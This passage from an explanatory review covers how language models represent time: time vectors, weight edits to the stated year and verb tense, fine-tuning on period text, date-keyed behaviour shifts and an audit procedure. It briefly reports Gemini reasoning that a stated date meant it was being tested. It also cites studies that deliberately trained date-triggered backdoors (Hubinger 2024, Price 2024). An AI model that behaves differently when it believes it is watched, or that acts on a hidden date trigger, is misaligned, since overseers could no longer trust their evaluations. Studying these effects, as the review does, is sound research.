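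Nylund and colleagues used T5, a Google model family from 2019, in three sizes from about 60 million to 3 billion weights. Their main data were news articles from 2012 to 2016, with about 47 million tokens of training text per year. They also fine-tuned models to summarize news and to classify texts by political affiliation. They trained all the weights in the smallest model. In the two larger ones they used low-rank adaptation, which needs fewer computing resources, and changed only some of the attention weights.

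This is the founding work on time vectors, but its models are old and small by current standards. Later tests have used models of similar size or smaller, so it is unknown whether the time vectors of a current large model have the same structure.

### Years that drift and months that repeat

Nylund and colleagues first measured how much a model's performance drops when its fine-tuning year and its test year differ. The drop grew roughly linearly with the number of years between them. It was small for predicting news, where perplexity rose by about 1.7 percent per year of difference in the smallest T5 and 0.5 percent in the largest. It was much larger for classifying political affiliation, where scores fell by 8 to 10 percent per year.

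The vectors also became less similar as the years moved apart, and performance fell as similarity did. The correlations were between -0.74 and -0.87 for predicting news (negative because lower perplexity is better) and between 0.63 and 0.67 for the other two tasks. They are probably somewhat inflated, because the reported significance levels fit a calculation that includes each year's comparison with itself, where similarity is 1 by definition and performance is usually best.

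Nylund and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of the smallest T5 on the news from each of 58 months and tested every copy on every month, for 3,364 combinations. The copies did best on their own months, but they also did a little better on the same calendar month in other years than on other months. This pattern appears as stripes twelve months apart in a grid of the results, and a grid of the similarities between the vectors shows the same stripes.

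| Fine-tuning month and test month | Perplexity compared with the average for the test month |
|---|---|
| Same month, same year | 4.36% lower |
| Same month, different year | 0.04% higher |
| Different month, different year | 0.77% higher |

Among models from the wrong year, those from the right season do better by about 0.7 percentage points. The table leaves out models from different months of the same year, but one can calculate that they average about 2.7 percent below the overall average, because the differences for each test month must add up to zero. Moving to a different year therefore worsens results by about 3.5 points, five times as much as moving to a different season.

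The stripes can appear without anything like the circle of months that Engels and colleagues found in activations. December news covers Christmas shopping and winter weather every year, so a model fine-tuned on one December's news will predict the next December's slightly better even if nothing in the model represents the calendar.

### Mixing two years to get the years between

Suppose an archive has text from 2012 and 2016 but nothing in between. Nylund and colleagues tried to make a model for the missing years by mixing the two time vectors:

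τ(mix) = α τ(2012) + (1 − α) τ(2016)

With α = 0.5, this is a plain average. The table gives results for the largest T5 model, averaged over the intervening years. For political affiliation, the first and last years are 2015 and 2020.

| Model | Perplexity on news (lower is better) | Summary score | Affiliation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the first year | 13.92 | 38.56 | 0.689 |
| Fine-tuned on the last year | 13.84 | 35.09 | 0.697 |
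| Average of the two vectors | 13.77 | 38.86 | 0.777 |
| Best mix for each year | 13.75 | 40.11 | 0.794 |
| Fine-tuned on the test year itself | 13.65 | 42.36 | 0.834 |

For news, the last-year model's perplexity is 13.84 − 13.65 = 0.19 higher than that of a model trained on the right year, a difference of only 1.4 percent. Averaging lowers perplexity by 13.84 − 13.77 = 0.07, which closes about 37 percent of the gap. Because the figures are rounded to two decimals, the true share could be anywhere from about 32 to 42 percent. Averaging helps more for political affiliation, where it closes 58 percent of a much larger gap. It helps least for summaries, where it improves on the better of the two single-year models by only 8 percent of the distance to the target.

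The improvement seems to come at least partly from the order of the years. The best mix contained more of the 2012 vector for 2013 and more of the 2016 vector for 2015, and mixing helped most in the middle of the range. The same happened with months, where Nylund and colleagues mixed January and December to improve predictions for the months between them. Averaging two fine-tuned models can also help because the result draws on twice as much training text and the models' errors partly cancel, but that general benefit wouldn't produce this pattern. To separate the two effects, one could average two models fine-tuned on different samples from 2016 and see how much of the improvement for 2014 remains.

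### Extrapolating to later years

Text from a new year is easy to collect, but labeled examples of a task, such as articles paired with summaries, take longer. Nylund and colleagues therefore tried to update a task model using only plain text. They took a model fine-tuned to summarize news from 2012, and added the difference between two vectors from ordinary news text:

τ(2016 summaries) ≈ α₁ τ(2012 summaries) + α₂ τ(2016 text) − α₃ τ(2012 text)

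The method assumes that summarizing 2016 news differs from summarizing 2012 news in the same way that 2016 text differs from 2012 text, so the second difference can be used in place of the first. It improved the two larger models on later years, usually by more the further those years were from the starting year. On political affiliation, it did not improve the smallest model, and it made the middle one worse for the first two years but better for later ones.

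Setting α₂ and α₃ to zero, which leaves only a rescaled copy of the 2012 task vector, also improved performance on later years in many cases. That copy contains no information about 2016. Rescaling only strengthens or weakens the effects of the fine-tuning, including whatever it taught the model about the task itself. Some of the improvement from the full formula must therefore have nothing to do with time.

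The full formula generally beat scaling alone, especially over longer gaps, but it also had more chances to score well by chance. Nylund and colleagues tried 324 combinations of nine values of α₁ and six each of α₂ and α₃, and reported the best one for each target year. Scaling alone had only nine settings to choose from.

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, object to this way of choosing the settings, because it needs labeled examples from the future that a real user would not have. They ran a stricter test with models of 70 to 770 million weights. It covered news, academic papers, satellite images and yearbook photographs, and used only past data. They trained on each period in turn, starting from the previous period's weights, and then tried to continue the trend:

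θ(future) ≈ θ(now) + α (θ(now) − θ(before))

This did worse than keeping the latest model. No method they tested, including averaging past models, consistently beat the latest model. For news summaries, they also chose α using future data, to give extrapolation its best chance. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative. A negative value means a step back toward the older model worked better than a step forward.

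Multiplying all the latest weights by a single number below 1 helped in language modeling and news summaries, but did poorly on the other datasets in the test. Madaan and colleagues suggest that weights grow during repeated fine-tuning, which makes the model overconfident about text it hasn't seen, and that shrinking them corrects this. A similar effect might explain the scaling result for time vectors, although there the scaling applies to the difference from the original model rather than to the whole model.

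The same experiments cast some doubt on how orderly the weights are. When Madaan and colleagues trained each period's model from the previous one, the weights followed a smooth path through time, but that smoothness is partly a result of the procedure. The path was disjointed and noisy when they instead started every period from the same pre-trained model, as Nylund and colleagues had done.

### Why averaging every year failed

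If mixing the weights for two years helps with the years in between, averaging the weights for all the years might give a model that is good at every period. Nylund and colleagues tested this on all the years, using the smallest T5.

| Model | Perplexity on news | Summary score | Affiliation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-year model | 34.45 | 38.95 | 0.710 |
| Average of all years | 34.70 | 33.05 | 0.608 |
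| Years added only if they help | 34.45 | 38.95 | 0.720 |
| One model trained on all years together | 29.17 | 40.07 | 0.785 |

The average was worse than the best single year on every task. The more selective method starts from the best year and adds another vector only if that improves the result. On news and summaries, its scores are identical to those of the best single year, so it apparently added no other vectors.

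Averaging dilutes whatever is particular to one year. Each time vector has a part that all years share, such as the general style of news articles, and a part of its own. An average of five keeps the shared part whole but only a fifth of each year's own part. It also moves less far from the original weights. If five vectors have the same length L, and each pair has a cosine similarity of c, their average has length

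L √( (1 + 4c) / 5 )

With c = 0.5, for example, that is 0.77L. Joint training has no such limit. Nylund and colleagues conclude that a model suited to several periods lies outside the region that the single-year models enclose.

The contrast between 34.70 and 29.17 overstates the difficulty of combining periods, because the joint model had five times as much training as each single-year model. When Nylund and colleagues trained the same T5 on the months in order, its perplexity kept falling on every year, including years it had already finished training on. More news of any date evidently helps a model this small. On 2016 news, the 2012 model's perplexity is only about 2.2 points higher than the 2016 model's (35.72 against 33.51), less than half the 5.5-point gap between the average and joint training. A joint model trained on a fifth of each year's articles would be a fairer comparison.

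### Time, or what people were writing about

A time vector contains everything that distinguishes one year's text from the text the model learned in pre-training. The 2016 vector presumably reflects the US election, the Brexit referendum, any new names and phrases, and perhaps a tendency to treat 2016 as the present. Subjects and vocabulary change gradually, so even vectors that reflected only those changes would become less similar as the years moved apart, and mixing two of them would still help with the years between. The seasonal stripes also suggest that the vectors reflect more than the date, because a representation of the date alone would put December 2013 next to January 2014 and give it no special connection to December 2015.

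Vocabulary can't fully explain the effects of a model's period if it means the stored vectors for individual words. Nylund and colleagues took a small T5 fine-tuned to classify political affiliation in 2015 and replaced only its word vectors with those of the 2020 model. Its score on 2020 data stayed at 0.590. Replacing everything except the word vectors raised it to 0.799, almost exactly the score of the full 2020 model (0.800). The larger models also showed the effects of the period, even though low-rank adaptation had left their word vectors unchanged. The change is therefore in how the model processes words. Topics could still play a part, because a model can learn in its later layers that a politician's name now goes with a different office.

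Swapping parts between models is a crude test for language modeling. On tweets, a 2015 model had a perplexity of 6.69 on 2020 text. Replacing any one part with its 2020 version raised the perplexity to between 13 and 17, but replacing all the weights lowered it to 5.79. Parts from two separately fine-tuned models may not work together, whatever period they come from.

The obvious missing measurement is which year the model treats as the present. One could add the 2012 and 2016 vectors separately to the same model and check whether it switches verb tense at a different year or gives a different date when asked. One could also change only the dates in a text.

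### Changing only the years in the training data

Van Adrichem and colleagues did the latter with OLMo 2 1B. Besides the version fine-tuned without any years, which gave the year as 2021, they made eight versions by keeping all the examples and shifting every number from roughly 1000 to 9999 by a fixed amount, ranging from -35 to +200. With a shift of +35, the Moon landing happens in 2004, and a town of 5000 people has 5035. The news, people and vocabulary stay the same. The experiment is therefore close to the reverse of a time vector, where the text changes and the dates are only one part of that change.

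The table compares the results with two kinds of direct edit to the weights. "Stated" means the declarative current year, and "tense" means the associative current year.

| Target | Shifted data: stated | Shifted data: tense | Stated-year edit: stated | Stated-year edit: tense | Tense edit: stated | Tense edit: tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 | 1988 | 2023 | 2023 | 1988 |
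| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 2005 | 2023 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 | 2008 | 2022 | 2023 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2017 | 2022 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2023 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 | 2041 | 2020 | 2023 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 | 2058 | 2022 | 2023 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 | 2223 | 2020 | 2022 | 2223 |

Fine-tuning on shifted years always brought the model's stated year to within a year of the target, but it changed the year at which the model's verb tense switches only when the target was in the near future. In all four models shifted into the past, the tense still switched at 2020. The 2017 model's switch was therefore within three years of its target even though fine-tuning had not moved it.

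One reason for this asymmetry could be the amount of pre-training text that conflicts with the new examples. Shifting the data forward adds past-tense sentences about the 2030s and 2040s, which few pre-training texts discuss. Shifting it back would have to make the model treat the 1990s as the future, even though many pre-training texts describe the 1990s in the past tense.

The models shifted forward to 2029, 2041 and 2058 also fit poorly across the whole range of years. Their scores on the cross-entropy measure from the tests with dated prompts were 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52. Lower is better, and giving both tenses equal probability scores 0.69, so these models must have strongly favored the wrong tense for many of those years.

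The model for 2223 has the opposite problem. It first switches at 2022, about two centuries early, yet its score is a respectable 0.31. If it had favored future verbs in every year from 2022 to 2222, each of those 201 years would have added at least 0.69, and the average over all 351 years from 1900 to 2250 could not have been below 0.40. So the model must have returned to past verbs for a considerable part of that range. The shifted data may not be the cause, because a model with ordinary fine-tuning scored about the same when its prompt gave the year as 2223. Models this small may behave erratically on years that rarely appear in their training data, which can't be seen from a single switching year.

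### Separate edits for the stated year and the verb tense

Weight editing changes a few of the model's weight matrices by calculation instead of by ordinary training on many examples. It relies on the idea that an MLP matrix W works like a lookup table, which turns an input pattern k (such as the one that follows "The current year is") into an output Wk that helps determine the next word. To get a new output v for that pattern, the editor can add a correction:

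W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

Multiplying W′ by k now gives exactly v, while any pattern at right angles to k gives the same output as before. For the stated year, van Adrichem and colleagues used ROME, a refined version of this correction designed to disturb other patterns as little as possible. For the verb tenses, they used MEMIT, which makes many such corrections at once and spreads them over several layers, here layers 7 to 10.

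Each edit worked as designed. The edit for the stated year hit all eight target years, and the edit for verb tenses came within six years of all eight, with tense scores of 0.10 or better. Neither edit had any useful effect on the other measure. After the tense edit for 1988, the model used future verbs for years from 1988 onward but still gave 2023 as the current year.

The tense edit generalized across wordings, since the training sentences had the form "In [year] he" or "During [year] they" and the test used "In [year] there". It had to generalize less across years, because the training set included 80 percent of the years between the old present and the new one, along with others on either side. The edit therefore changed the tense year by year. Nothing in these results suggests that the model keeps a single value for the present and compares every year with it. If it did, changing that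 value should have been enough to change the tense, and the stated year might have changed as well.

Someone who only wants an updated model could try applying both edits together. That would probably shift both measures, since each edit works alone, but the measures would agree only because the editor had changed both. The edits would not update anything else that depends on the present, such as people's ages or who currently holds an office.

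### Fine-tuning on historical text

The language of news changed little between 2012 and 2016, but over a century language changes enough for readers to notice, which gives researchers another way to judge what fine-tuning has changed. *Living Machines* (2020) describes an early attempt with BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. The researchers fine-tuned it on nineteenth-century books in four steps, starting with those published before 1850 and ending with those from the 1890s, and kept a copy of the model after each step. The copies filled the same gap in a sentence with different words, though the researchers admit they picked a good example.

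Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested whether fine-tuning can make a modern model write like someone from 1914. They first had GPT-4o continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914, and used a separate model trained to date texts to estimate when the continuations were written. Most of them looked like twenty-first-century writing, and showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one didn't help. They then fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from the period. They compared the distribution of estimated dates with that of real passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was 0.31 to 0.35 for GPT-4o and 0.002 for the fine-tuned model.

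A judge that only estimates dates may rely on superficial features of style, so Underwood and colleagues also recruited expert readers. The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently when the passages were written. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany, and another was about beriberi, which many writers blamed on a fungus. The researchers turned each passage into a question and fine-tuned five copies of GPT-4o-mini so that each could answer questions it had not been trained on. The readers got four answers to a question and had to pick out the one that was the original passage.

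| Source of the answer | Times chosen as the original | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 45 | 30% |
| Real passage, 1905–1914 | 83 | 56% |

Readers chose either the fine-tuned model or the real passage 128 times, and they were right 65 percent of the time. With perfect imitation, that would have been 50 percent. Fine-tuning on about 200 passages, for less than 30 dollars, thus brought the model much closer to perfect imitation, but readers could still tell the difference more often than chance.

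The follow-up study, *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the comparison depends on the model and the measure. It tests models on 866 questions drawn from texts published between 1831 and 1930. Depending on the question, the model has to fill in a missing sentence or phrase, write a passage that a particular kind of author might have written, or supply facts or draw conclusions as of a given date. One program estimates the date of each answer's style, and another classifies the answer as written by a human of the period or by a language model. Scores in the table are out of 100, except the error, which is in years.

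| Measure | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | GPT-6 Astra, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 65.6 | 38.9 | 93.0 |
| Writing for a given context | 44.0 | 53.8 | 71.4 |
| Knowledge and inference | 68.9 | 62.7 | 96.1 |
| Style fits the date | 65.8 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| Average error in years | 27.5 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Resembles human writing of the period | 11.9 | 88.4 | 23.7 |

Fine-tuning made GPT-4.1's style fit the period almost perfectly, but its scores for filling in text and for knowledge fell. It improved by 9.8 points at writing for a context, just short of the 11 points the *Chronologic* team requires to treat a difference as reliable. The table also shows that the earlier finding about prompts is out of date. GPT-4o's answers in this test looked 79 years too recent on average, whereas GPT-6 Astra's were only four years off without fine-tuning. Prompts still don't remove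 a recognizable artificial manner. The researchers mention dialogue full of misplaced "thees" and "thous", and women who are too pious.

A second part of the test measures whether a model gives the real answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones, which avoids having to judge generated text. Fine-tuning the small Qwen2.5 7B on period text raised its accuracy on missing-text questions from 8.6 to 36.2 percent, but its accuracy on knowledge and inference questions fell from 37.0 to 34.4 percent. Answers to the missing-text questions are long enough for style to determine which one the model rates as more probable. This suggests that fine-tuning taught the model how people of the period wrote but little about what they knew.

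Training from scratch on old text does seem to affect both. Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights trained only on text from before 1931, scored 44.0 percent on knowledge and inference, compared with 34.1 percent for a version of the same size trained on web text. When it had to write its own answers, it did far worse than current commercial models, scoring about 20 on knowledge.

A model trained from scratch on historical text has no later text to draw on, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps what it learned before. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) calls this contamination "leakage" and measures it by comparing small models trained from scratch on text from five consecutive periods with larger models fine-tuned on the same text. Turning a historical model into an assistant can also introduce modern content, because the example answers used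 for that step are usually modern. To prevent this, *A Language Model from 1913* allowed only words from its historical sources in the example answers.

These studies evaluate the fine-tuned models' style and knowledge, but not which year the models take to be the present. A model could write convincing 1910 prose and still answer "2023" when asked for the date, as OLMo 2 did after its verb tenses had shifted to 1988. Fine-tuning could also change the year a model assumes, since training on only outdated bird names can make a model answer unrelated questions as if it were in the nineteenth century.

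## Tracing a change in behavior to a date

Suppose a company uses an assistant to check expense claims. The assistant gets 5 percent of the claims wrong when the date in the system prompt is given as March 2026, and 8 percent of the same claims wrong when it is given as March 2031. Only the date differs, so this is a date-keyed shift. The date could have produced it in at least four ways.

| Route | How the date would act | Result that would point to this route |
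|---|---|---|
| Digits | "2031" changes the output as any small change of wording can | "Form 2031" has a similar effect, and writing the same date differently changes the effect |
| Assumed present | The model treats 2031 as now | Other answers that depend on the present change too, and changing the assumed present without a date in the prompt has the same effect |
| Unfamiliar events | The prompt mentions things missing from the training data, and the model treats the task as fiction or a test | The effect follows the unfamiliar content, even if the prompt gives no date |
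| Period persona | The date evokes how people of a period wrote and what they knew | The language, facts and opinions of that period appear in answers to unrelated questions |

### The date as a change of wording

*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with each date of 2024 in turn in the system prompt and changed nothing else. None of the test questions had answers that depend on the date. For each model, the researchers calculated the percentage-point difference in accuracy between its best and worst dates.

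| Test | Average of nine models | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 4.8 | 7.3 |

These figures overstate the effect of a typical date because they compare the two most extreme of about 365 dates. The differences also depend on the number of problems. Eight of the nine differences on GSM8K are multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the researchers used about 132 of its 1,319 problems. If the model got 20 of those right or wrong at random on each date, and its results on the rest stayed the same, the best and worst dates would typically be about 10 points apart.

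Repeated runs with the same date gave identical output, so changing the date did change the answers. But the effect had no consistent direction. The median correlation between accuracy and the time of year was 0.02. On a given date, two models taking the same test were both above or both below their yearly averages 51 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. The answers that changed were mostly ones where the model was nearly undecided. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84 percent to answers that stayed the same on all dates and 42 percent to those that changed.

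The variation across dates looks like a general sensitivity to prompt wording. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.78 percent of the average, both across dates and across six versions of the system prompt with different instructions. Changing the user's location in the prompt had a similar effect. Longer outputs were more sensitive, probably because a different word early in a solution can change the reasoning that follows.

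Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues show that the date can change answers that have nothing to do with it. They did not try numbers that aren't dates, so we can only infer that the date has this effect as a string of characters. The inference is plausible because the direction linking years to verb tense in OLMo 2 also responds to other four-digit numbers in the early layers.

They also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model whose provider adds the date to the prompt, and found that its accuracy varied by up to 4 points within a week. They ran every test twice for each date, and both runs gave identical scores. But they could not set the date here, so they can't rule out that something else about the service changed from day to day.

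### The date as a new present

If the model treats the date in the system prompt as the present, the effect should depend on how that date relates to others, such as the training cutoff. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) provides some evidence of this for Llama 3.2 3B. It searches for the dates that reduce performance the most, which in this model happens through refusals. Changing the knowledge cutoff stated in the prompt to 1900 removes most of the loss. The date's digits alone can't easily explain this, because the date itself stays the same.

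Of 25 refusals, six mention the date, year or cutoff, for example with the phrase "as my knowledge stopped in 1963". But the cutoff isn't the whole explanation, because the exact date string also matters. A band of years causes refusals in Llama 3.2 3B, while only particular dates do in Llama 3.1 8B. These are also extreme cases. The largest loss of accuracy from a randomly chosen date was 10.4 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With plausible dates, the loss almost disappears, although individual answers still change.

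A date can have a much larger effect on questions whose answers depend on it. Vietnam redrew its administrative map in 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests which version of the map models use. For places that the reform merged into others, all 16 models gave only the old answer 80 to 100 percent of the time when the system prompt contained a date before the reform. Twelve of them did so at least 89 percent of the time without a date. The other four (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer) did so 6 to 70 percent of the time without a date, and a date after the reform lowered this to between 0 and 38 percent.

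A model should respond to a date this way, and the result shows that some current models do. It doesn't establish that the date changed the model's general sense of the present, because the model could also have read the date as specifying which map the question was about. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a stated year can change the year a model gives when asked but leave its verb tenses unchanged. An experimenter who suspects that the date changed the model's sense of the present should therefore measure both the year it gives and its verb tenses, under the same prompts that produce the shift.

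Two separate weight edits to OLMo 2 1B, one changing the year it states and the other its verb tenses, would allow a more direct test because they need no date in the prompt. If "2041" in the prompt raises the error rate on some task and one of the edits for 2041 also raises it, the model's assumed present is a likely cause. A negative result would be weaker evidence, since neither edit changes everything that depends on the present.

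### Events the model has not seen

A prompt from after the training cutoff often contains unfamiliar names and events as well as a late date. The main evidence that this can affect a model's behavior comes from users of Gemini 3. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a conversation in which the model treated a newsletter as fiction. According to the summary of its reasoning, it did so because the system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025, which the model placed in the future, and because the newsletter mentioned GPT-5, which the model did not treat as real.

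The post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports similar reasoning in February 2026. When its author asked who leads the US Department of War, the model found news reports from 2026, and its reasoning included the possibility that they were satire. In another conversation, the reasoning treated the stated date, February 12, 2026, as evidence that the model was being tested. The post says that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, and the visible drawback was the extra reasoning.

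The reasoning text in these conversations contained such statements, but we can only infer that unfamiliar events caused them. The conversations included both the unfamiliar events and the date, so we can't separate their effects. We can also only infer that the statements would change what the model does in a more consequential task. This matters for safety testing, because a model might behave differently if it treats a real task as a test.

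An experimenter could separate the effects of the date and the content by pairing dates before and after the cutoff with both familiar and unfamiliar content. Putting a late date on a familiar recipe would show the effect of the date, while putting an old date on a report about GPT-5 would show the effect of unfamiliar content, although the mismatch might cause confusion of its own. The experimenter could then use probes that distinguish future from past events to check whether the model processes the unfamiliar version differently, but only after ruling out that the probes respond to topics.

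### The outdated bird names experiment

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported that a model can take on the outlook of another century after learning something very narrow. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for three passes over 208 examples. Each example asked for a bird species, and the answer was a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. The names came from *The Birds of America*, John James Audubon's illustrated work of 1838. The examples contained no other historical facts.

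The fine-tuned model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were in the nineteenth century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model to use the former German names of cities that are now in Poland or the Czech Republic. That model then behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s.

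Betley and colleagues explain the result by comparing three things the model could have learned: to remain a modern assistant, to adopt a nineteenth-century persona in general, or to adopt one only when asked about birds. In terms of probability,

P(persona | examples) ∝ P(examples | persona) × P(persona)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each answer in the training data has a probability of 0.5 under a nineteenth-century persona and 0.01 under a modern one. Over 208 answers, the nineteenth-century persona fits better by a factor of 50²⁰⁸, or about 10³⁵³, which would outweigh almost any initial preference for the modern assistant. But the persona that applies only to birds fits just as well as the general one, so the choice between those two depends on P(persona), the initial preference that comes from the model and the training method.

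The researchers suggest two reasons why the model adopts the general persona rather than one limited to bird names. GPT-4.1's training data includes many texts by people from the nineteenth century, but none by anyone who writes like a person from that century only when naming birds. The fine-tuning was also light, so it probably drew on what the model had already learned. They point to related work on harmful medical advice, where models needed larger weight changes to learn a narrow form of bad behavior than to learn a broad one equally well. They did not make this comparison for the bird names.

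They call the explanation post hoc and distinguish it from being able to predict what a new dataset will do. The explanation alone also doesn't account for differences between models. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on 600 examples with outdated bird names, and at most 10 percent of answers to general questions showed the persona. They note that Betley and colleagues had also found a much weaker effect in open models.

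The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's answers don't appear to share one year, either. The United States had 26 states in 1838 and did not have 38 until 1876, when the telegraph was more than thirty years old. This fits a persona better than it fits a single changed value for the present. Betley and colleagues use "persona" to mean a set of behaviors that have the nineteenth century in common but need not form one coherent character.

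The experiment shows that a persona can spread to unrelated tasks once fine-tuning has changed the weights. It doesn't show that a date in a prompt can do the same, because the fine-tuned model showed the persona without one. Models can adopt a period's style on request, as GPT-6 Astra did for Underwood and colleagues, and steering can produce older varieties of a language, as An and colleagues found. Neither result shows that a date alone evokes a persona, because the researchers asked for the period or added it to the activations. To show that, an experimenter would have to put "1885" in the system prompt, ask about medicine or good manners without mentioning the period, and find answers typical of the time. A persona evoked by a date is also an unlikely cause of a shift between March 2026 and March 2031, because the model has no texts from 2031 to imitate, only fiction and forecasts about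 it.

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to behave differently depending on the date (Betley and colleagues in the same paper; Hubinger and colleagues, 2024; Price and colleagues, 2024). Their results show that training can produce such shifts, but aren't evidence that the shifts arise without deliberate training. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that phrases that a model had been trained to respond to by switching its output language act partly through the attention heads that handle language in ordinary text, but they did not test dates.

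### The claim that GPT-4 wrote less in December

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some suggested that it had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. According to CIO Dive, Rob Lynch, head of product at UniCourt, found that GPT-4 Turbo wrote longer answers when the prompt gave the month as May rather than December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* puts the difference at 5 percent and calls the hypothesis unproven. CIO Dive also reports that some users had trouble reproducing the result.

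The claim was both that the product had changed and that the date caused the change. Users noticed the change over several weeks, during which many things other than the date could have changed. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change wasn't intentional. Lynch tested the date separately, but compared only two months. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later found that almost any change of date alters some answers, so a difference between "May" and "December" isn't evidence that December is special.

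A better test would include all twelve months, and December would have to stand out from the other eleven. December would have the shortest answers in one of twelve such tests by chance, but the chance of it coming last on both that test and a second, unrelated task would be 1 in 144. *Dating the Model* covers a full year of dates and gives some evidence against a shared December effect on accuracy, because such an effect would make the models' scores rise and fall together, and they didn't. But its tests were multiple-choice, so they don't measure how much a model writes.

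### Tests on models released in 2026

No published test of a model released in 2026 appears to vary only the current date on tasks where the date should make no difference. *ViAdminShift* varies the date for several recent models, but the date is relevant to its questions. The closest controlled experiment concerns dates attached to sources.

Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its version date and the date someone downloaded it. For example, the older version of a page on the ice hockey player Jordan Harris listed his team as the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one listed the Boston Bruins. The question asked for his team on July 16, 2025, when the newer version was already online. In one condition, the newer version had a download date of July 16 and the older one July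 17. In the other, the researchers swapped the download dates.

Changing the question's date to that of the older version reduced the share of correct answers by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open models tested on 595 pages, even though the download date has no bearing on the answer. Qwen2.5 72B's share fell from 77 to 28 percent. The models mostly switched to the outdated answer, and telling them to ignore the download date barely helped.

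On a separate set of 128 pages, the average scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error. On invented records, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14 points when set to low reasoning effort, but almost all of its answers still contained the right name. The answers had become longer or more hedged and no longer matched the expected answer exactly. At high effort, both models got everything right.

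Since the two commercial models always do some reasoning before answering, this comparison can't show whether reasoning or some other difference protects them. Switching reasoning on did reduce Qwen3.5 35B's loss from 30 to 11 points. The date in a system prompt may also work quite differently from one attached to a source, so small effects in this experiment don't guarantee small effects there.

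### An audit procedure

Someone who suspects a date-keyed shift can test for it in six steps.

1. **Fix the tasks and the scoring.** The right answers should not depend on the date. For the expense claims, this means removing any rule about how old a receipt may be.
2. **Vary only the date.** Use a baseline date, several others and a version with no date, always in the same format and place. Turn off web search, and check that the provider doesn't add a date of its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Qwen3 gave the correct date through one service even with an empty system prompt.
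3. **Mix the conditions.** Run the dates in random order instead of one after another.
4. **Add controls.** Put the same digits in something that isn't a date ("Form 2031"), write the date in another way ("the fifth year after 2026"), and make a harmless change to the wording that involves no number.
5. **Correct for the number of comparisons**, and repeat any positive result on new tasks.
6. **Patch the date's activations**, if the weights are available.

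The third step guards against changes in the service. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) repeatedly gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem and found that the model's average score varied with the hour and the day of the week. If an experimenter ran all the 2026 prompts on Monday and all the 2031 prompts on Thursday, this variation could be mistaken for an effect of the date in the prompts.

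Oh and colleagues ran two controls that are a good model for the fourth step. In the first, they replaced the download date with a field saying how the page had been obtained, and accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points. In the second, they wrote the question's date as "January 16, 2025" and kept the download dates in the form 2025-01-16. Accuracy still fell by 32 to 53 points, so the effect doesn't require the two dates to be identical strings. But both forms contain "2025" and "16", so this control doesn't fully rule out digit matching. Writing the whole date in words would be a stricter test.

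Refusals need to be counted separately from wrong answers. *The Date You Didn't Set* points out that automatic scoring often records a refusal as a wrong answer, which makes unwillingness to answer look like a loss of ability. In the expense example, a refusal would send the claim to a person, which is much less harmful than approving a false claim.

Correction matters because testing many dates makes a false alarm likely. If an experimenter makes eleven independent comparisons with a baseline and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in each, the risk of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of comparisons, so the p-value for each date must be below 0.05/11 = 0.0045. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, one 12.5-point drop in following instructions had a p-value of 0.017, which would be significant in a single test but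 is above the paper's corrected threshold of 0.0021.

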